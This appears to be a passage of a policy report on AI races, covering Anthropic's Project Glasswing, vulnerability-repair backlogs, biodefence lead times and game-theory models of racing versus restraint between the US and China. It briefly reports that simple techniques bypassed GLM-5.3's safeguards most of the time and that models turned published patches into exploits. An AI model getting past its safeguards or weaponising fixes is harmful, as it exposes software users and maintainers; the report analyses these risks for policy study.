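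She admits that the buffer may be too short. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Several threats could arrive at once, or the companies that run critical infrastructure might be too slow to change. If AI advances very quickly, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was a large practical attempt to prepare defences before a capability spread. The model could find previously unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic withheld it from general release and on 7 April launched Project Glasswing to let defenders use it first.

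Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven other launch members: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

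The model soon found flaws that people had long missed. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. In a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

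In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October Anthropic moved the original members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

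By then the buffer for this capability had largely run out. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws by practising on computer security tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access. A follower can therefore lengthen the buffer too, though two weeks leaves little time for repairs.

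In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged on Anthropic's behalf that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and also noted that the model could help defenders.

GLM-5.3's weights were released less than five months after Glasswing launched. That gap is shorter than Barry's lag, but Barry's lag compares overall scores, and a follower can acquire one dangerous ability before it matches the leader's overall score. Some partners had also used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch, so their head start was a little longer.

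Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to judge its results, and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. The evidence since supports his concern about patches more clearly than his doubts about the model.

### The queue for repairs

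Defenders could meet the deadline for a single flaw. Anthropic said in May that developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Installing the patch takes longer. The rating company Moody's found that flaws under attack typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in the magazine that published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). If those three months are added to the two weeks, the total is three and a half months, which leaves roughly three months to find and check the flaw. However, Anthropic's average can only include patches that developers had already finished, and those were probably the easier ones.

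Thousands of flaws pose a different problem because maintainers cannot repair them all at once. Suppose the maintainers of a set of programs can repair 100 flaws a month, and the programs contain 1,200 flaws that a new model could find. With older tools, the maintainers find 100 a month, fix each one when they find it, and finish in a year. The new model finds all 1,200 in the first month, but the repairs still take a year. If attackers get the model after six months, 600 flaws remain open. That number would be the same even if the model found every flaw in one day, but doubling the repair rate would reduce it to zero.

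The public figures from Glasswing show such a queue. Poireault describes a review by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws as it stood on 2 November. Leaving out duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 5,276 flaws:

| Status in Anthropic's ledger | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 4% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 | 92% |
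| Not yet reported | 193 | 4% |

The ledger includes only some of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had produced, most of which nobody had checked. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total number of candidates rose by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

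VulnCheck's figures make the record look worse than it is. In *Glasswing*, the writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026) checked them against Anthropic's dashboard and found that they were accurate but left out many repairs. The dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) publishes both the ledger and overall counts, lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. It covers only open-source software, so it excludes any repairs Microsoft or Cisco made to their own products. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

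The vulnerability queue grew despite 629 repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for 22 May.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +650 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | +100 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +550 |

Even if all 629 patches went to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. GLM-5.3 came out about three months into that period. At 100 repairs a month, clearing all 4,458 unpatched flaws would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more, though this overstates the time because many of the reports were recent and some will turn out to be mistaken.

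### Who does the repairs?

Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who must check each vulnerability report before acting on it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check its findings, having reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking.

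Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. In May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

A complete list of flaws would still help if maintainers could pick out the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, if only 100 of the 1,200 flaws mattered, the maintainers could fix those in the first month. But Claude's severity ratings give little guidance on which flaws to fix first. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

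Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to raise the share that get fixed. Cornelißen's own project sent maintainers 120 findings, each with reproducible evidence, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project covers only 15 pieces of software, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone could check tens of thousands of findings as thoroughly.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster, because their paid engineers know the code and can release a fix without persuading anyone else to accept it. Anthropic's business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In May, Anthropic also reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time".

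AI could also write the patches, but people still have to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading models repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The success rate was low. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. These results are a reason not to rely on fully automatic repair, though six difficult cases can't show how well AI repairs ordinary bugs.

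Publishing a patch creates a further deadline because it reveals the flaw to attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users, though similar attempts on Chrome failed. A three-month delay in installing updates is therefore dangerous even when a patch is ready well before the capability spreads. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, then delivering them quickly.

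### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

More people and machines are now looking for software flaws and finding them. VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by 9 November. At that pace, the year's total would be about 109,000, compared with roughly 48,000 in 2025. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, though public records leave out flaws that people have found but not disclosed.

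More recorded flaws can mean more attacks even if attackers use the same share of them. If that share were 1% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would rise from about 480 to about 1,090. But defenders know about recorded flaws, and attackers might have used some of them unnoticed anyway. So the figures do not show that AI has made computers less safe overall.

Attackers have so far exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that maintainers first fixed the flaws most useful to attackers, or that attackers have not yet had time to exploit the rest.

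By late October, defenders were visibly strained. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a run of disclosures of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert sees the overwork among emergency responders as evidence that the system was coping, and he expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

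Defenders have to close many ways into a system, while an attacker needs only one. But defenders can read their own source code, and one repair can protect everyone who uses a program. Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders eventually, once developers can remove flaws before releasing software, and thinks the main danger is in the years before then. This reasoning is plausible if existing code contains a limited number of serious flaws, but less so if developers add new ones as fast as AI removes them.

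Defenders do not have to close every way in, because an intruder usually has to pass several barriers. Suppose an attack must get through three independent barriers, each of which fails one time in five. The attack succeeds once in 125 attempts. If better AI makes each barrier fail half the time, it succeeds once in eight. Adding two more barriers of the same kind lowers that to once in 32, even if nobody has found the particular flaw the attacker used. In AISI's December tests on networks with stronger protection, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 could complete the hardest one.

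### Why biology is harder

Biological knowledge can spread through AI about as fast as hacking skill. The non-profit SaferAI assessed Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind leading American models in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the biology tasks in the test that could have harmful uses.

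A developer can copy a software patch to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine takes much longer because it has to go through trials, and then factories have to make a dose for each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines to finish large trials in Western countries took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was far faster than usual. A country of 100 million people that makes 10 million doses a month would need another ten months to give everyone one dose. If the capability spread after six months, this defence would be more than a year late.

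Attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so T is longer than it is for hacking. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can make T longer still. She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many pathogens, both of which can start before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker would choose.

A few months' lead in AI therefore helps biological defence less than it helps software defence. A country that waits to prepare until its best model can design a pathogen has started too late, whether or not it leads. Most useful preparation depends on factories, stockpiles and public health agencies, which a follower can fund as easily as a leader.

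### Could a follower buy the same defences?

Garrity points out that AI's value in finding security flaws goes well beyond any single frontier model, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same bugs without a frontier model. In an example from VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

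A leader can argue that it sees the danger first. General precautions help against many attacks, but defenders need the new model, or one like it, to know which flaws it can find and which of their barriers it can get past. Mythos Preview was useful to Firefox's developers because it found many flaws that their previous tools had missed.

But a country does not always have to lead to get early access. Organisations in more than 15 countries joined Glasswing without their governments having to pay for a frontier laboratory. An ally of the leader can follow and still receive a warning. The United States could not count on the same treatment if China led, and a Chinese laboratory under government control might hand its discoveries to spies instead of software maintainers. Early warning is therefore a reason for at least one country in an alliance to race, but not for every member to.

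For an American lead to protect Americans, the leading laboratory must also share what it learns. Anthropic chose to do so through Glasswing, but a government that wanted to break into foreign networks might prefer to keep some of the flaws secret.

Racing can also give criminals a dangerous capability sooner. If the United States does not develop the capability, a rival may do so four months after the United States could have, and criminals may get it from an open model six months after that. If the United States goes first and the six-month lag is the same, criminals get it in month six instead of month ten. Defenders have six months to prepare after the capability is first developed in both cases, but by going first the country loses four months of general preparation.

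In return, it gains control over who has the capability during the buffer. American defenders can use those months if the United States leads, but a hostile government that led could spend them attacking. This is a good reply if the rival would go first, but a much weaker one in Sullivan and Feldman's World Four, where China is not racing.

Defenders with little money are worse off than either argument implies. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced security tools, but by June it had invited about 200 organisations into Glasswing. Z.ai used this gap to justify publishing its model. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and that control should not be left to a few companies with closed models.

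Open models help defenders, but attackers get them on the same day. A small hospital may also have no one to run the model or install the fixes it recommends. In June the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users. Organisations without engineers would still need money to hire them before they could act on the warning.

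Repairing widely used software at its source is a cheaper way to reach such organisations, because they get the fix whenever they install an update. Funding maintainers is therefore a good use of public money. Anthropic's initial commitments included 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source groups. That ratio is only a rough guide to the balance between finding and fixing flaws, because partners can also use the credits to write patches. Still, the queue suggests that maintainers needed a larger share.

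### When defensive racing is the best choice

The decision rule can include these defences. In this example, v and h stay at 10, both lags at three months and K at 50. Once a capability has spread, attackers do 5 units of harm a month until the country's defences are ready. A defence programme costs 20 and takes five months, while ordinary repairs take 15 months. For simplicity, the example assumes that defences stop all harm once they are in place.

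A country that races without the programme gains 30 from its lead, loses 50, and then loses another 60 to 12 months of attacks, ending at −80. The programme subtracts 20 but shortens the attacks to two months, which prevents 50 units of harm, so a country that races with it ends at −50. Defensive racing is therefore better than plain racing here.

The comparison with a follower depends on when the follower can start.

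| When the defence programme starts | Racing defensively | Following with the same defences | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the leading country reaches the capability, and the follower sees it | −50 | −60 | Race defensively |
| The same, but a secretive rival leaves the follower unaware for three months | −50 | −75 | Race defensively |
| Four months before anyone reaches the capability | −40 | −30 | Follow |

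When the rival's progress is visible, the follower loses 30 while only the rival has the capability, then 10 to other attacks, and spends 20 on defences. A secretive rival makes this worse by delaying the defence programme. If the follower can forecast the capability and prepare for it without having it, it is exposed for only one month and saves more by not racing than it loses by being second.

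Defensive racing beats following with the same defences when the value of the lead, plus the extra harm a follower would suffer, exceeds K. This is most likely when a dangerous rival would otherwise go first in secret and when defenders need the new model itself to prepare. These conditions fit hacking better than biology. But defenders can use the early start only if copying is slow enough or repairs are fast enough.

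Spending on the wrong part of the defence can cancel the benefit. If the 20 units go only to finding flaws faster, and repairs still take 15 months, the defensive racer ends at −100. That is worse than racing without the programme (−80) or following with no special defences (−90).

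## How does the rival's reaction change the choice?

The decision rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, assuming that if one country does not go first, the other will, either certainly or with probability p. But the rival also has a choice, which depends partly on what it expects the other side to do. China may race harder if the United States races, but if the United States holds back, China may either relax or use the chance to get ahead.

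### RAND's game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that choose at the same moment, each without knowing what the other will do. A country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Four numbers determine what each should do:

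- **A** is what the country in first place receives.
- **B** is what the country in second place receives, from using AGI once the other has developed it.
- **c** is an expected cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates. It is less than a half.

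If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from a half to 1 − x. The gain is worth (0.5 − x) times the difference between first and second place, and the price is c. Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear c whatever this one does, so c doesn't affect the choice. Accelerating is then better whenever first place is worth more than second.

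Suppose x is 0.2, A is 100, B is 40 and c is 10. The left side is 0.3 times 60, or 18, which is more than 10. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

| This country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 70 | 42 |
| Accelerate | 78 | 60 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries do it and end up with 60 each. They would have had 70 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

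If the left side is smaller than c, mutual restraint becomes stable, since neither country gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

### What copying does to the game

Abraham and colleagues do not study copying, and they acknowledge that their game leaves out second-mover advantage. Changing B to represent copying is this report's application of their model, but it is a natural one because a country that can quickly reproduce its rival's AGI does better in second place.

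Suppose easy copying raises B from 40 to 80. The left side falls to 0.3 times 20, or 6, which is less than 10. If both countries hold back, each now expects 90, and accelerating alone would bring only 86, so restraint can hold. It can still fail, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 80 if it does the same and 74 if it holds back. With the other numbers unchanged, restraint becomes possible once B passes about 67.

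A window of vulnerability brings B back down. If the second-place country expects to lose 30 from an attack before it catches up, B falls from 80 to 50, the left side rises to 15, and both countries accelerate again. Sullivan and Feldman's first two premises therefore move B in opposite directions.

A − B also matches the left side of the earlier decision rule, vL + hM. With three-month lags and no fixed loss, vL + hM was 60, the same as A − B in the first example. With one-month lags it is 20, or 50 after adding a fixed loss of 30. Unlike the rule, RAND's game also assumes that extra effort improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it, and that some of the cost falls on the rival.

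If one country is worse at copying than the other, its fear of coming second can be enough to start a race. Suppose China would receive 80 in second place because American laboratories leak, while the United States would receive only 40. The United States then accelerates whatever China does. China would have been content with mutual restraint, but once the United States accelerates, China prefers 80 to 74 and accelerates too.

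If second place were better than first, neither country would accelerate, even if its rival did. With B at 110, for example, accelerating would lower a country's expected payoff by 3 before counting c. Firms play the same waiting game in markets where imitation is cheap.

Abraham and colleagues list other limits of the model. In it, both countries have the same payoffs, the same information and the same view of the danger. The shared cost is as large when one country accelerates as when both do. AGI is certain to arrive, there are only two players, and neither sees the other's move before choosing its own. The model also omits the public backlash that accidents caused by haste might provoke, which could slow the country that hurried. A and B combine the rewards of developing AGI with those of adopting it, although the United States may be pursuing one and China the other.

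### When the rival can respond

In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress and can change their minds.

In this example, the numbers are the same as in the first, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, each country earns 5 a round if both stay at baseline and 4 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 6. If the rival would always stay at baseline, accelerating is worth 132 in total and restraint only 115. But if the rival would respond by accelerating permanently from the next round, the country that accelerated first can expect only about 100. That prospect makes restraint the better choice, even though the single-round game was a prisoner's dilemma.

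The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no next round to carry it out in. In this example, it stops working once the chance of AGI arriving in each round is above about 55%. It also depends on the rival noticing in time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while.

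*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Individuals playing a game are a poor stand-in for governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that a bigger lead would persuade a rival to give up.

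### Racing by skimping on safety

In RAND's model, each country either accelerates or does not. An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models how much safety each competitor chooses to give up. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster, which is worth zero to everybody.

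A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The losers receive 1 minus their "enmity", which measures how much they mind another team's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. To overtake, the second team must set its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. If losing is worth nothing to the second team, it will do so whenever that leaves it any safety at all. The leader can then stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If losing is worth half as much as winning, the second team stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety is down to 0.4. If losing is worth 80% as much as winning, the leader can stay ahead while being completely safe.

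In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Easy copying lowers enmity by making losing less painful, but it also reduces the lead by keeping the second team close behind. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and the lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 0.2. A leader whose rivals copy quickly may therefore have less to fear from losing but be under just as much pressure to cut corners.

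More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows every team's ability. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. Disaster becomes more likely because a team that sees a rival close behind knows it must take risks to stay ahead. This goes against Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a more open race might be more stable, although she was concerned with states attacking each other out of uncertainty, and the model doesn't include attacks.

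Competitors could also raise the value of second place on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will give part of an enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the losers value those causes as much as their own success, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. In the example above, the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If the losers think the donations are 40% as bad as a disaster, its safety rises only to 0.32. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. However, a winner with that much power might refuse to pay. The problem would be worse between governments, which have no court above them.

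### When second place is worth nothing

The bleakest of these models assumes that the follower receives almost nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two countries that are already racing and must decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays for deployment, and it takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same catastrophe.

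Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe. If either country deploys, each has an expected loss of 40 from catastrophe. If the prize is worth 40, the leader expects 32 from it, which leaves it at −18 after subtracting the deployment cost and the expected loss. The follower ends up at −40. Each country would rather lead than follow, so one of them deploys even though it expects a net loss.

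A worse catastrophe does not reduce leading's advantage over following. If the catastrophe means a loss of 400, leading is worth −58 and following −80, so the difference is still 22. In this example, a country prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but leading is worth more than zero only if the prize is above 62.5, or above 112.5 with the larger catastrophe. In the range between, a country prefers to lead even though leading is worth less than zero. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the danger grows.

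A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival is under even more pressure to deploy first. If the United States believed that its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and China's only 70%, its loss from following would be 60 instead of 40. It would then deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. China may believe the reverse, in which case concern about safety pushes both countries to move faster.

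Tan's game and RAND's agree more than Tan's contrast between their results suggests. In RAND's game, too, the size of the catastrophe, c, stops affecting the choice once the rival is accelerating. Tan assumes that somebody is about to deploy, so the follower suffers the catastrophe without having caused it. If both countries would wait, waiting avoids the catastrophe, so its size matters again.

The other crucial assumption is the follower's share of the prize. If the follower received 40% in the first example, following would be worth about −27 and leading −31, so neither country would want to go first. At about 44%, the suicide region disappears. Tan proposes an agreement to share the prize and a large deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. He admits that a deposit big enough to solve the whole problem would be impossible, since it would have to be twice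 the loss from global ruin.

Tan sets the follower's share near zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner command of every field, including war. That estimate may be right if the leader can turn a short lead into permanent control, but it doesn't apply if a rival has an equivalent system three months later and still has its nuclear weapons.

### When a country would pause out of self-interest

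*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by allowing a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

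The formulas give the conditions under which pausing serves a state's own interest. The table applies them to two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. Each figure is how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to serve a state's interest, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

| What the loser receives | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
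|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% of a win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Half of a win | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Suppose a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a win is good. The two states then race if the winner takes everything. If the loser receives half, a mutual pause is stable, though each state still needs to trust the other. In every row, a state must fear catastrophe far more to pause alone while its rival keeps racing than to join a mutual pause.

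Roussel and colleagues also describe a lopsided case, which they call "subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both went at the same pace, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. If the loser gets nothing, the leader pauses because it is likely to win without taking risks, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. If the loser gets half, the follower pauses as well.

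Two features of the model make it less reassuring. A "pause" still ends with one of the states winning safely, so it is closer to careful development than to a halt. The model also ends the race when one state wins, but in reality the loser might soon build its own, less careful superintelligence, and easy copying makes that more likely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but President Trump rescinded it early in 2025. Their evidence is also mostly Western, and a mutual pause would require China's government to share this fear.

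All four models give second place a value, and in each of them a low value favours racing.

| Model | What second place receives | If it receives little | If it receives more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | B | Both accelerate, unless the shared cost is very high | Mutual restraint also becomes stable |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 minus enmity | The leader gives up most of its safety | The leader can afford to be safe, if its lead stays the same |
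| Tan | A share of the prize, assumed near zero | Countries deploy at an expected loss | The urge to deploy first disappears |
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 − W | A pause needs an extreme fear of catastrophe | A moderate fear is enough |

The disagreement between Tan and the others is largely about AI and war, so more game theory will not settle it. Someone who expects a three-month lead to decide everything should believe Tan, while anyone who expects the follower to catch up with modest losses has reason to think restraint is possible.

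### Is China racing?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, but it can do so only if China does, and China will not, so America cannot. He notes that people in the AI industry often make this argument while admitting that they know little about China.

Suppose we change RAND's game slightly so that accelerating costs a country 9 of its own money, on top of the shared cost. The better choice for the United States then depends on what China does. With B at 40, if China accelerates, the United States gets 51 by accelerating and 42 by holding back. If China stays at baseline, the United States gets 69 by accelerating and 70 by holding back. It should accelerate if it sees more than a 10% chance that China is doing so. If the United States were better at copying, raising B to 50, that threshold would be 40%.

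China's position could be quite different. If B is 80 for China because it copies easily, it would gain only 6 by accelerating and lose 9. China would then choose to follow whether or not the United States accelerated. If Washington knew this, it would hold back, and both countries would be better off.

Much of the evidence suggests that the Chinese government prefers to follow and concentrate on adoption. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools, with particular emphasis on robots. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials set on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes America as betting on the most capable models and China on deploying good-enough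 ones at scale, at home and abroad. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) takes a similar view, and adds that the Chinese threat has helped Silicon Valley resist regulation.

Spending also suggests that China is not racing to reach AGI first. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government determined to win that race would probably have secured more money for its companies.

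China's plan for 2026 to 2030, which its legislature passed in March, supports both sides. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to help make China a global leader in AI and other technologies, though Chan reads the phrase as aimed particularly at semiconductors. But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that most of the plan's language on AI development repeats an existing programme to promote adoption.

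China's five-year plan is weak evidence of a national race to AGI because the goal it states is vague. Less than half a sentence in about 140 pages mentions AGI, encouraging people to explore ways of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The meaning of that phrase is disputed. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that it has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and may be better translated as "general-purpose AI".

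The case that China is racing rests more on its companies. The Wire China argues that observers were wrong to take Beijing's focus on economic growth as a sign that China did not believe in AGI, and that the strength of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 exposed the mistake. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, accepts that China cares more about practical uses but counts dozens of companies making competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

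Both accounts can be true, since a government can put adoption first while its laboratories try to build frontier models. It is harder to tell whether China is following by choice. Chan attributes its strategy partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a lack of chips and capital, and either cause would produce much the same behavior. Chinese companies have worked hard to obtain American chips for their flagship models, which suggests that at least some of them would do more at the frontier if they could.

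China's present behaviour is also weak evidence of what it would do if the United States stopped, because a follower three months behind does not have to decide whether to lead until the leader slows down. The evidence makes an all-out Chinese race for AGI look unlikely today, but it does not lower the chance that China would take the lead if the United States stopped to anywhere near 10%.

### Does racing speed up the rival?

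In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that racing defeats its own purpose because AI knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its competitors. They think this works in both directions, so Chinese advances would also bring American ones forward.

Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could produce large gains, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where America was strongest, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate on their own. An older example involves two American companies. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used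 it to overtake Google.

They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. They also accept that recursive self-improvement might make a lead last, but only if its returns were exponential, and they doubt that they would be.

How much racing speeds up a rival depends on how much the rival borrows from the leader. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months of normal progress away for the leader and 16 for the follower. Suppose also that the follower makes half of its progress on its own and gets the other half from the leader. If the leader doubles its pace, the borrowed half doubles too. If the leader stops, the follower can still learn from the leader until it catches up, and then continues alone at half speed.

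| Leader's pace | Leader has the capability | Follower has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Double | Month 6 | Month 11 |
| Normal | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| Stopped | Never | Month 28 |

If the leader doubles its pace, the follower reaches the capability about five months sooner, and the leader's own lead grows by less than a month. Arbel and Tokson are right about that. Society would also have less time to prepare for a capability that both countries would soon have.

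The usual reply is that a rival which is racing anyway will not stop. In the bottom row, the follower still gets the capability, and gets it first. If the chance of winning led it to double its efforts once it drew level, it would get there in month 16, as soon as if the leader had carried on at the normal pace. This is a good argument against the leader stopping on its own. It is a much weaker argument for doubling the pace, because the leader also comes first in the middle row, and because Arbel and Tokson want America to keep a lead, not to stop, while weighing costs and benefits as it would for any other technology.

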